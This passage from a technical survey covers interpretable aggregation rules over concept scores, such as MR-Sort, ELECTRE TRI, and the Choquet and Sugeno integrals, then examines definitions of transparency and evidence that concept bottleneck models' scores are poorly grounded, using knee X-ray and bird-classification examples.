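For the knee films, suppose every threshold is 0.5 and the required majority is 0.7. Narrowing and spurs each have a weight of 0.4, and calcification has a weight of 0.2.

| Film | Narrowing | Spurs | Calcification | Weight passed | Average score | Severe? |
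|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | pass | 0.6 | 0.5 | no |
| B | pass | pass | pass | 1.0 | 0.5 | yes |
| C | pass | fail | pass | 0.6 | 0.8 | no |

Film C has by far the highest average, and its narrowing and calcification scores are as high as possible, but they can't make up for a spur score 0.1 below the threshold.

The weights matter only because they determine which groups of criteria are sufficient, so they are easy to misread. Calcification has a weight of 0.2 here but never affects a decision, because narrowing and spurs together reach the majority without it, and neither reaches the majority with only calcification added. If the required majority were 0.6, any two signs would be enough, and calcification would count as much as the others despite having half their weight.

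Since each score is compared only with its own threshold, the scores don't need a common scale. If a developer rescales the CLIP similarities for one phrase and adjusts the threshold to match, every decision stays the same. Pelissari and Duarte compare each score with a class limit and convert the difference into a degree of preference between 0 and 1. A Choquet integral then combines these degrees.

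### Partial credit and vetoes

MR-Sort is a simplified form of ELECTRE TRI, a method from 1992 that Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, describes in detail. MR-Sort treats spur scores of 0.49 and 0.50 as differently as 0 and 1. ELECTRE TRI softens this jump with two tolerances for each criterion, qⱼ and pⱼ. A score gets full credit if it is at least bⱼ − qⱼ and no credit if it is at most bⱼ − pⱼ. Between these points, the credit is

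(cⱼ − bⱼ + pⱼ) / (pⱼ − qⱼ).

With q = 0.05 and p = 0.15, film C's spur score of 0.4 gets half credit. The film's total rises from 0.6 to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, so it now counts as severe. Film A's score of 0.1 still gets no credit.

A veto excludes an input from a class if even one score falls too far below the threshold, whatever the other scores are. Suppose the required majority is 0.6, so that films A and C both qualify as severe under plain MR-Sort. If the veto on spurs is set 0.3 below the threshold of 0.5, a film needs a minimum score of 0.2 on spurs. Film A scores only 0.1, so it is no longer classed as severe, but film C still is. In ELECTRE TRI, the veto also takes effect gradually.

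These refinements add parameters. For n criteria and p classes, ELECTRE TRI has 3n + np + 1 parameters, and MR-Sort without vetoes has np + 1. With the ten concepts and four grades of Koh and colleagues' knee model, ELECTRE TRI would have 71 parameters and MR-Sort without vetoes would have 41.

ELECTRE TRI still adds up weights, so it can't express every list of sufficient groups. No weighted sum of signs can represent the rule "narrowing and spurs, or calcification and swelling," and neither can MR-Sort. Non-compensatory sorting, the general model, drops the weights and lists the sufficient groups. The only restriction is that adding a criterion to a sufficient group must leave it sufficient. Four criteria allow 168 such lists, and seven allow more than 2.4 trillion.

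### Finding the thresholds and the groups

Ersek Uyanık advises analysts against asking a radiologist for the weights directly, because the same weights mean different things in different models. It is safer to ask her to classify invented cases. For example, the analyst might describe a film with extreme narrowing and spurs but no calcification. If she calls it severe, narrowing and spurs are enough for that class, and so is any larger group that contains them. If she doesn't, neither the pair nor either feature alone is enough. A few well-chosen questions can therefore settle many groups. The analyst can then find each threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

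If the model is learned from labeled examples, she doesn't have to answer these questions. A solver searches for the weights, thresholds and majority that best reproduce the labels. The search is a mixed-integer program because each comparison with a threshold has only two outcomes. According to Ersek Uyanık, solvers can handle up to about 100 examples, and larger sets require approximate methods. Researchers used one such method to predict the ASA score, a grade that patients receive before surgery. *An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (2017) describes how to learn the general model instead, by turning the search into a logic problem for which fast solvers exist.

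Minoungou and colleagues extend the search to criteria whose direction is unknown. For example, a substance in the blood of cattle may indicate a disease, but veterinarians don't know whether high, low or intermediate levels do so. The program can replace the single threshold with an interval and pass either the animals whose levels are inside it or those whose levels are outside it. The distance from the middle of the interval then serves as an ordinary criterion. In principle, this would let a majority rule use a concept such as beak length for a species with a medium-length beak.

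### Justifying a decision to the person it affects

*Accountable Approval Sorting*, by Belahcene, Chevaleyre and colleagues, studies how a committee can justify its decisions while revealing as little as possible about its votes. An auditor checks whether all the decisions together could have come from the announced type of rule. An applicant needs a stronger justification, which shows that the opposite decision in her case would be incompatible with earlier decisions that everyone accepts.

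Both answers rest on the theorem that a set of decisions fits non-compensatory sorting exactly when thresholds exist such that, in every pair of an accepted and a rejected case, the accepted case passes at least one criterion that the rejected case fails. The sufficient groups of criteria don't appear in this condition, so the committee can satisfy an auditor without disclosing them.

The theorem can also justify the decision on film A. Suppose the radiologist has classified film B and two more films, D and E, and accepts these decisions as precedents.

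| Film | Narrowing | Spurs | Calcification | Severe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| D | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | no |
| E | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | no |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | to be decided |

Film B exceeds film E only on narrowing, so the narrowing threshold must be above 0.4 and no higher than 0.5. If film A were severe, it would have to pass a criterion that film D fails. Film A exceeds film D only on narrowing, so the threshold would have to be above 0.8. This contradicts the first bound, so film A can't be severe. The patient can follow this argument without learning any weights. Dominance alone wouldn't show this, because film A scores higher than both rejected films on narrowing.

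*A Model for Accountable Ordinal Sorting* (Belahcène, Labreuche and colleagues, 2017) likewise explains decisions with argument patterns that match the model's rules. But such an argument shows only that a decision is consistent with the precedents, not how the committee reached it. In one of the paper's examples, a committee of five approves three of six candidates by simple majority. The same result could come from a committee in which the fifth member's approval is enough by itself and the third member approves nobody.

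### The Sugeno integral

MR-Sort reduces every score to pass or fail. The Sugeno integral keeps the order of the scores but does no arithmetic with them, which makes it suitable for ordinal grades such as "mild" and "severe." Like the Choquet integral, it uses a weight μ(A) for every group A of criteria:

S(u) = max_A min( μ(A), min_{j∈A} uⱼ ).

Each group's value is the smaller of its weight and its lowest score, and the result is the highest value of any group. The result is high only if some group has a high weight and all its scores are high.

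We reuse the group weights from the Choquet example: 0.2 for each single sign, 0.8 for narrowing with spurs, 0.4 for each of the other pairs, and 1 for all three signs. In film A, narrowing and calcification both score at least 0.5, but the pair's weight limits its value to 0.4, and no other group has a higher value.

| Film | Average | Choquet integral | Sugeno integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.4 |
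| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The Choquet integral still ranks film C first, while the Sugeno integral ranks it below film B. Abbaszadeh and Hüllermeier (2020) prove in *Machine Learning with the Sugeno Integral* that comparing the Sugeno integral with a cut-off β is equivalent to applying a list of if-then rules. Each rule uses one of the smallest groups of concepts whose weight is at least β, and an input belongs to the class if all the scores in at least one of these groups reach β. With a cut-off of 0.5, the only such group is narrowing and spurs, so the classifier makes the same decisions as the MR-Sort model with a majority of 0.7.

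The integral compares scores with each other and with weights, so all of them must be on the same scale. Abbaszadeh and Hüllermeier create this scale by replacing each value with its approximate rank among the training examples, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. They choose the cut-off first, then find the group weights with a linear program that penalizes examples on the wrong side of it. Another setting, k, limits each rule to k conditions.

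They tested the method on 12 tasks from 11 datasets with 120 to 1,000 cases each, on subjects such as breast cancer, car fuel economy and the quality of arguments. The table gives error rates with 80 percent of the data used for training, averaged over 100 random splits. The first column of numbers is the mean across the 12 tasks.

| Method | All 12 tasks (%) | Mammography (%) | Employee selection (%) | Lecturer evaluation (%) |
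|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugeno integral | 16.4 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| 2-additive Choquet integral | 16.1 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 16.1 |
| Logistic regression | 16.2 | 16.4 | 6.7 | 16.6 |
| Monotone rule ensemble | 16.6 | 16.8 | 8.6 | 15.7 |
| Decision tree | 17.9 | 19.8 | 8.3 | 14.3 |

The decision trees did worse overall, and the other methods performed about equally well. On these tasks, a classifier that ignores the distances between scores loses almost nothing on average, though it loses about four points on employee selection. All the datasets are small tables of measurements or ratings, so the result may not hold for scores that a network computes from images.

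### Trees and logic rules over concepts

A decision tree tests one concept at a time, and each result determines the next test. A tree for the knee films might first test whether spurs score at least 0.5 and, if so, test whether narrowing does too. The explanation for a decision is the path through the tree. Film C fails the first test, so its explanation is only that spurs score below 0.5. Trees can represent any interaction between concepts, but ordinary training doesn't prevent a higher score from leading to a less serious class. Trees can also be less accurate than smoother rules, as they were in Atienza and colleagues' comparison with Choquet integrals on CIFAR-10.

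A neural network can also produce a separate logic rule for each input, such as "narrowing and not calcification" for one X-ray and "narrowing and spurs" for the next. Each rule is short and easy to check, but the reader sees it only when the decision is made, as with weights that change with the input.

Concept-based memory reasoning, a design from 2024, instead stores a limited set of learned rules for each class. A network selects one rule for each input, and the model applies it to the concept scores. A radiologist could review all the stored rules beforehand and reject one that diagnoses severe arthritis from calcification alone. She still couldn't always predict the class from the scores, because the network also uses the image to select a rule.

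### Boosted trees as a few curves

Many small trees together are usually more accurate than one. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the trees before it, and the model adds up their outputs. With the 100 rounds that the popular program XGBoost runs by default, a ten-class problem takes about 1,000 trees if each class has its own model, which is too many for anyone to read. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that trains such trees on CLIP concept scores and then rewrites them in a readable form.

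The rewriting relies on a theorem about functions of several variables. Under mild conditions, the total for class y splits in exactly one way into a constant, a curve for each concept, a surface for each pair, and terms for larger groups:

f_y(c) = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(cⱼ) + Σ_{j<l} fⱼₗ(cⱼ, cₗ) + …

To make the split unique, we require each term to average zero when we fix the scores of any smaller group of its concepts. A pair term therefore contains only what the single-concept curves can't express. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) gives the algorithm that estimates these terms from a set of trees.

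Bénard and colleagues keep only the terms that contribute most to the variation in a class's total, so that each class uses a chosen number of concepts on average. They check whether each remaining curve mostly rises or falls, then retrain the trees, allowing only these concepts and directions. The method allows terms for pairs of concepts, but their experiments use only single-concept curves because pairs would quickly reach the small limit on concepts. The tested models are therefore additive, like those with a value curve for each criterion.

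The curves nevertheless resemble thresholds. Many are nearly flat at low scores, change steeply over a short range, and then flatten again. Once a score is past the steep part, raising it further does little to make up for weak scores on other concepts. A straight line can't reproduce this shape, and that limitation matters most when a class has only a few concepts. The table compares these models to sparse linear layers that use the same CLIP scores. Accuracy is averaged over classes.

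| Dataset | Classes | Linear, 5 concepts per class (%) | Hoeffding, 5 (%) | Linear, 10 (%) | Hoeffding, 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 57.5 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| EuroSAT satellite images | 10 | 83.0 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| RESISC overhead images | 45 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| CUB birds | 200 | 44.1 | 40.4 | 64.5 | 62.6 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 41.2 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 66.9 |

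The curves help most on ImageNet and least on CUB, where they do worse than straight lines. Bénard and colleagues attribute this to CUB's 30 training images per species, too few to estimate flexible curves well.

A prime implicant can explain a single prediction. It is a minimal set of concepts whose scores guarantee the predicted class, whatever the other scores are. For one EuroSAT image of a highway, seven concepts contribute to the highway total, and four of them are in the prime implicant: on-ramps, bridges and intersections, lane markings, and docks. The concept "natural and organic growth patterns" lowers the total by 4.7 and could lower it by about 9, but the model would still predict a highway.

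With ten concepts per class on EuroSAT, the guarantee includes an average of 4.7 concepts for each class, compared with 4.8 for the linear model. The curves thus improve accuracy more than they shorten explanations. These averages understate how much a reader would have to check, because the predicted class must score higher than every other class. On CUB, an average of 3.7 concepts per species means about 740 curve values across all 200 species.

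Such guarantees are much easier to find for MR-Sort. In film B, passing on narrowing and spurs guarantees "severe." In film C, failing on spurs alone guarantees "not severe."

### The rule families compared

The table compares the main families for a decision between two classes with n concepts. The parameter counts include the cut-off.

| Rule | Parameters | Interactions | Compensation | Does a higher score ever count against the class? | What a reader needs to reproduce a decision |
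|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | n + 1 | None | Full, at a fixed rate | Only with negative weights | One product per concept, then the total |
| Additive curves | Several per concept | None | Rate varies along each curve | Only where a curve falls | One reading per curve, then the total |
| 2-additive Choquet integral | About n²/2 | Pairs | Weaker with minima, stronger with maxima | No | The scores, their order, and the single and pair weights |
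| MR-Sort | 2n + 1 | Through the majority | None beyond passing a threshold | No | Which criteria pass, and their total weight |
| Sugeno integral | Up to 2ⁿ − 1 | Any group | Very limited | No | Whether any listed group reaches the cut-off |
| Decision tree | A concept and a threshold per test | Any along a path | None in general | Possibly | One path |
| Stored rules with a selecting network | The rules and the network | Any within a rule | None within a rule | Possibly | The selected rule, which the scores alone don't reveal |
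| Weights computed for each input | Those of a network | Any, through the network | Rate changes with the input | Possibly | The weights for that input, which the scores alone don't reveal |
| Hoeffding model, as tested | Depends on the trees | None | Limited where curves are flat | Yes, for concepts with falling curves | One reading per selected curve, then the total |

With 200 bird species, weighted sums and curves still identify the species with the highest total, but MR-Sort requires ordered classes, and species have no order. A developer could train a separate pass-or-fail rule for each species, but a photograph might then satisfy several rules or none, and the developer would need another rule to choose a species.

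## What would make such a classifier transparent?

If a majority rule classes a patient's knee X-ray as severe, she can check the decision with three comparisons and a sum, provided she accepts the scores. Whether this makes the classifier transparent depends on the definition of transparency. Some definitions concern the aggregation rule, some the whole model from pixels to class, and some how the model learned, so a two-stage classifier can be transparent under one definition but not another.

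### Simulating, decomposing and training

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine-learning papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated transparency, an understanding of how the model works, from explanations added afterwards. He distinguished three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns training, for example whether we can prove that the learning algorithm will arrive at a unique solution. Lipton notes that humans have none of the three.

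Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A person can easily add up three weighted scores for a knee film, but would have to work through thousands of products to simulate a full linear layer for CUB's birds. Lipton concludes that a very large linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes a model's size from the work needed for one prediction, since a reader of a huge decision tree follows only one path. Even if the aggregation rule is short enough to simulate, no person can simulate the classifier from the pixels onward if the concept predictor is a deep network.

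Decomposability is harder to judge. Lipton warns that linear models lose simulatability when they have very many features, and decomposability when those features are heavily engineered. A concept score is very heavily engineered, because a network with millions of parameters computes it. The concept's name seems to restore the intuitive explanation, but only if the name is accurate. A radiologist learns little from a weight of 0.4 on "bone spur" if the score responds to something else. Even when the features are accurate, a feature's weight can depend on which others the model includes. In Lipton's example, a model may associate flu vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

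Algorithmic transparency can hold for one stage but not the other. Suppose a developer trains g first and then fits a two-class logistic regression to its scores with an elastic-net penalty. The regression is guaranteed to have a single best solution, but training g is not. If the developer trains both stages jointly, the regression loses that guarantee too.

### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

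Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no single definition of interpretability works for all purposes. An interpretable model usually has a constrained form, such as a short list of rules or a score that can only rise as a certain feature increases. She criticizes the practice of keeping a black box and training a second model to explain it.

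If a second model built to explain a classifier reproduced it perfectly, nobody would need the original. If the two agree only 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which. Even when the outputs match, the explanation can be wrong, because two models can reach the same answers from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data.

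Black boxes also cause practical problems. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see this may not know to allow for it. The score requires more than 130 entries, so if clerks mistype one percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms contain at least one error.

Rudin argues that on tables of meaningful features, black boxes usually lack the large accuracy advantage that might justify these drawbacks. Three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offenses predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most one percent when the data stayed the same. Readable models helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions considerably. She also expects accurate simple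 models to exist elsewhere, because a finite dataset often permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, known as the Rashomon set, and a large set probably includes a simple one. This makes an accurate simple model plausible for a given task but doesn't guarantee one.

She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

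Rudin considers several objections to interpretable models. Companies can't easily profit from a model that anyone can copy, and she sees no remedy except policy, such as a lump-sum payment for a model that becomes public. Interpretable models take more expertise and computing time, but she thinks a flawed decision about bail or treatment is worse. If a black box finds a hidden pattern, a flexible enough interpretable model might find it too. Some people also fear that applicants will game an open model. Rudin answers that in a well-designed model, a person can raise her score only by improving what the score is meant to measure. Lipton's example of credit scores suggests that this is difficult, since borrowers can lower their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit, without becoming better able to repay.

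Accuracy is a more serious problem with images. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that the breakthrough studies in which models matched medical experts at reading images all used deep learning, and he doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace it. Rudin's answer is to constrain the network itself. One design from her group compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from the training images, such as the head of a blue jay, and is about as accurate as the network it was built from. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models as evidence that image models can become more interpretable without losing accuracy. Grote calls such combinations of deep learning and readable parts "moderate" interpretability by design, while the "strong" kind uses a simple model throughout. He considers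 the moderate kind much more promising for medicine. A bottleneck with a deep concept predictor is of this moderate kind.

Some philosophers would drop the demand for interpretability. Alex John London argues that medicine accepts drugs whose mechanism nobody understands once trials show they work, and that it should treat classifiers the same way. Grote replies that a drug's effects often carry over from the trial to ordinary care, while a classifier may fail at another hospital. In Thailand, a model that had outperformed specialists during training could not use many eye photographs because the lighting was poor. A readable rule would not have fixed this, but a doctor who saw strange concept scores might have noticed the problem sooner.

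Rudin's argument partly supports the two-stage design. The aggregation rule itself computes the class, so it can't misrepresent that computation the way a separate explanation can. The Choquet trees that Atienza and colleagues trained to imitate an image network don't have this advantage.

But a concept's name is itself a short explanation of what a network computes, and it can be wrong for the reasons Rudin gives. She mentions a medical x-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable," which appears on images from a certain kind of machine. A "bone spur" score could depend on a similar marking, and the aggregation rule's weights would not reveal it.

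### Four conditions for a hospital in Lyon

Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) were building software for a group of hospitals in Lyon to predict which patient data, such as cholesterol or blood sugar, an endocrinologist will want to see in a consultation. They expected doctors to accept transparent software more readily, so they needed criteria for transparency that they could apply to a particular system. Their paper, *Transparency of Classification Systems for Clinical Decision Support*, defines a classification system as transparent if and only if it meets four conditions.

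| Condition | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Understandable | Every aspect of the system rests on notions that all its users studied in their training |
| Interpretable | The classifier gives its reasons and the risk of error for each result, an understandable account of its general process, and its overall error rates; the learning algorithm has understandable steps in as linear an order as possible |
| Traceable | Neither learning nor classifying involves chance |
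| Revisable | Users can change the classifier directly, or the learning algorithm can easily be adapted to learn from their feedback |

"Linear" here describes a procedure with few loops and branches, not a weighted sum. Richard's thesis, *A decision support system adapted to the constraints and the challenges* (2021), replaced the word with "easily reproducible."

Richard and colleagues then judged six learning methods by these criteria. The table treats decision trees and rule sets together, as they did.

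| Method | Understandable | Interpretable | Traceable | Revisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | No | No | Partly | No |
| Support vector machine | Not really | Not really | Partly | Not really |
| Nearest neighbors | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Decision trees and rule sets | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Naive Bayes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

They chose naive Bayes, which multiplies the probabilities of the patient's features as if the features were independent. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per feature, so naive Bayes belongs with the additive models. For numerical features such as age, they considered fuzzy clustering but rejected it because doctors don't study fuzzy sets. Instead, they divided each feature's range into equal intervals.

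Choosing naive Bayes over the neural network lowered performance only slightly. On the study's own data, naive Bayes had an F-measure (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.53, compared with 0.57 for the neural network. The data covered only 50 consultations, so both the size of the gap and which classifier performs better are uncertain.

The criteria also produce an odd ranking. Decision trees score lower because training chooses the branches with Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty that not all doctors have studied. Yet a doctor might reasonably call a decision tree more transparent than naive Bayes, because she can read and edit the finished tree but can't easily edit the probabilities in naive Bayes. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria reflect their own understanding of medicine as computer scientists and engineers, and suggest that clinicians could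 judge the explanations in practice.

A concept bottleneck model with a deep concept predictor fails the first condition, because "every aspect" includes the network. Its vocabulary passes, since radiologists study bone spurs. Traceability depends on the source of the scores. An image network normally gives the same image the same scores every time, but AnalyticScore samples its labels from a language model, so they can vary between runs. A user can revise the model by deleting a concept or changing a weight, but correcting a single score changes only one decision.

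### Only one interpretation

According to Sebag, decision analysts require a model not only to be intelligible but also to have only one interpretation. She equates the second requirement with identifiability, the property that Bresson and colleagues proved for trees of Choquet integrals. This requirement is compatible with Rudin's view of the Rashomon set, because Rudin welcomes a choice between different models that fit the data about equally well, whereas Sebag's requirement is that the chosen model should not have two sets of parameters with different interpretations.

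A two-stage classifier can fail this requirement even if its aggregation rule is identifiable. Suppose the total for "severe" is 2c₁ + 4c₂, where c₁ is the spur score and c₂ the narrowing score. A different concept predictor could output d₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/2 and d₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/2. The rule 6d₁ − 2d₂ would then give every film the same total, but one weight would be negative. Only the concept labels rule out this second version, because d₁ and d₂ match neither spurs nor narrowing. The labels constrain the scores strongly when g is trained on them alone, and less strongly in joint training with a small concept penalty. They do not constrain concepts that a method discovers by itself.

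*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes four conditions that cover both stages. A user must be able to predict the model's outputs, the model must keep only the information the task requires, its concepts must mean what they mean to the user, and its form must be one the user can reason about. Discarding unneeded information makes it practical to check the user's predictions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, but only 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no concepts. However, a user who can predict the class for all 1,024 understands only the aggregation rule, and she can still be wrong about the next X-ray if the model's concept of "bone spur" differs from hers.

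### Is the black box smaller, or only somewhere else?

However readable the aggregation rule is, the concept predictor is usually a deep network that nobody can read, which is a problem for all these definitions.

Arguably, the design still helps, because the opaque step only produces claims that a person can check. A radiologist can check "bone spur" by looking at the edge of the joint, whereas to check a severity grade she has to grade the film herself. Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary where people can verify or modify a result afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart. They are discussing whole decisions, but the same reasoning applies to a single concept. Lipton asks that explanations of contestable decisions rest on falsifiable propositions and let people change the decision if a proposition proves false. A concept score can supply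 the proposition, and an intervention can change the decision. If the radiologist confirms every claim and the rule uses only those claims, how the network found the spur doesn't matter for this patient.

That argument applies only to scores that can be right or wrong, which a raw CLIP similarity cannot be. It also requires someone with time to check them, which is realistic for ten signs in a knee but not for hundreds of attributes of a bird.

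The opposing view is that the bottleneck only moves the opaque step from predicting the class to predicting the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that a component that can be used to predict a concept may also contain other information. A radiologist who confirms that a spur is present has checked the concept the score is named after, but not everything the score's exact value conveys to the rule. Saralajew and colleagues add that a network may infer "curved beak" from features that indicate the species as a whole. Because the rule is trained on the model's own scores, it would then learn to treat "curved beak" as evidence of the species rather than of the beak's shape.

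In an extreme case, a network could recognize the species first and then output its attributes, which the aggregation rule would convert back into the species. On CUB, where the usual attribute labels are identical for all birds of a species, such a model could have perfect concept accuracy and a short, readable rule. Its explanation would still be backwards, since the model would have inferred attributes such as beak shape from the species.

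This example shows that the design alone can't guarantee transparency, but it doesn't show that actual models work this way. Which of the two arguments applies depends on how a particular model computes and uses its scores. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, compared ten designs on six points, including leakage, semantic understanding and robustness to small changes in the input, and found that none dealt with all six.

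### Claims that an experiment could refute

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that nobody can measure or refute the common claim that leakage makes a model uninterpretable before choosing a definition of interpretability. Lipton had asked for a specific definition ten years earlier. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the existing definitions don't tell developers how to design an interpretable model.

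The charge is fair when someone calls a model "interpretable" without saying more. But it doesn't show that leakage is harmless, and Espinosa Zarlenga defends only some forms of leakage. He evaluates models with substitutes for interpretability, such as concept accuracy and the effect of corrections, and each captures only part of what users want. For instance, the model that recognizes the species first would pass a test of concept accuracy.

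We can avoid much of the dispute over the word "transparent" by replacing it with four narrower claims. Some of them may be true of a model when others are not.

1. **The scores measure what their names say.** If someone covers the bird's beak in a photograph, the score for "curved beak" should respond. A score that stays the same probably rests on other evidence.
2. **The decision uses only the named content.** Two photographs that agree on every listed concept should give the rule nothing else by which to tell them apart. If the model still separates their species reliably, other information is getting through.
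3. **Corrections have the expected effect.** When a radiologist replaces a wrong score with the right one, the grade should change in the direction she expects, and over many films the grades should become more accurate.
4. **People decide better with the model.** Researchers can compare the decisions of people who see the concepts with those of people who see only a predicted class, or who work alone. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) addresses this claim. Even a model that passes the other three tests may fail here, for example if its users don't notice which scores are wrong.

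## Do the scores measure what their names say?

A concept score is grounded if it responds to the evidence a person would use to judge that concept. A grounded score for "curved beak" depends on the beak, not the background. A model can have high concept accuracy without grounded scores, because it can predict a concept correctly from other evidence.

The usual CUB labels make this easy because they are the same for every photograph of a species, so a model can predict them by recognizing the species. Saralajew and colleagues compared these class-level labels with the online workers' original per-image labels. The two agreed on only about 82 percent of image-concept pairs, which leaves about 20 disagreements per photograph. In nearly two thirds of these, the worker saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent, for example because only a minority of the species' photographs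 show it. In the rest, the class-level label marks an attribute as present but the worker didn't see it.

A model that reported exactly what the worker saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of 82 percent under the class-level labels. The models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on those labels reached about 95 percent, which is about 6 errors per photograph. To score that high, a model has to predict what is typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it. Some of the disagreement is due to workers' errors, but agreement rose no higher than 84 percent when the researchers kept only the answers that workers had marked as definite.

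### Saliency maps and masked birds

Doubts about grounding arose soon after these models were revived in 2020. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg color." This happened even when the concept predictor was trained only on concept labels. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspected that saliency methods might not suit concept models, so the maps are weak evidence by themselves.

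Other maps suggested that the labels were part of the problem. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that CUB concepts with similar scores often share a map. For one sparrow, "brown upperparts," "striped breast" and "bill shorter than head" all shared one. Someone who saw only one of these maps could easily believe the model had used the right part of the image. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), models trained on playing cards used distinct parts of the image for different concepts, but models trained on chest x-rays with class-level labels had very similar maps for all concepts.

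In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) drew a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the peak of each concept's map and checked whether it contained the body part that the concept describes. For standard concept bottleneck models, it did in only 12 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the image network. In one photograph, removing the bird's head lowered the probability of "gray forehead" only from 86.4 to 82.7 percent.

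That last test needs no saliency map. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) applied it systematically, covering the region a concept refers to and measuring how far the concept's score moved, then doing the same with a region that belongs to an unrelated concept. On CUB, a standard model's scores moved by 0.113 on average when the relevant part was covered and by 0.107 when an irrelevant part was. The label-free model's scores moved by 0.053 and 0.052. Covering a bird's tail didn't change the predicted tail color, which the model apparently inferred from the head and body. On photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls, the difference was larger, at 0.144 against 0.095.

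Raman and colleagues also prove that accurate concept scores don't require the right evidence. Suppose a model knows s facts about other parts of the bird, and each fact, when it holds, predicts the tail color with an error of at most α. If each fact holds in at least a share β of the photographs, a predictor that never looks at the tail can achieve an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ.

If the facts occur independently, the second term is the chance that none of them holds. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten facts, the bound is about 0.08, so the model can use the rest of the bird to get the tail color right in 92 percent of photographs.

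A concept's score can depend on pixels elsewhere in the image even when the concepts are uncorrelated. The researchers also trained networks on drawings in which each position contained a square or a triangle, independently of the other positions. Every network reached perfect accuracy, but in the deepest ones, carefully chosen changes to the pixels outside a shape's position could move its score by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such changes needn't resemble anything in a real drawing, so masking is the more realistic test. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the scores more consistent on ordinary images, both drawings and photographs.

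### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

In their audit of CUB models, Saralajew and colleagues tested how many birds could be identified from the concepts alone by giving several classifiers the per-image labels instead of the photographs. The best one, a small neural network, identified 37.5 percent of the test birds, whereas the bottleneck models in the audit identified 73 to 77 percent when trained on class-level labels. The true figure for concepts alone could be higher than 37.5 percent, because the workers made labeling mistakes and a photograph can show shades of brown that a yes-or-no label leaves out. The researchers treat 37.5 percent as the middle of a plausible range. Even so, the difference is too large to attribute to the concepts without further evidence.

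The extra accuracy may come from information that reaches the aggregation rule without passing through the scores. To test for this, the researchers used a standard jointly trained model and a concept embedding model, which gives its aggregation rule a vector for each concept. They froze each model and trained a new linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the concept scores alone. The bypass gap is the model's accuracy minus the probe's.

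| Model | Labels | Own accuracy (%) | Probe on scores (%) | Probe on yes-or-no scores (%) | Probe on vectors (%) | Bypass gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 |
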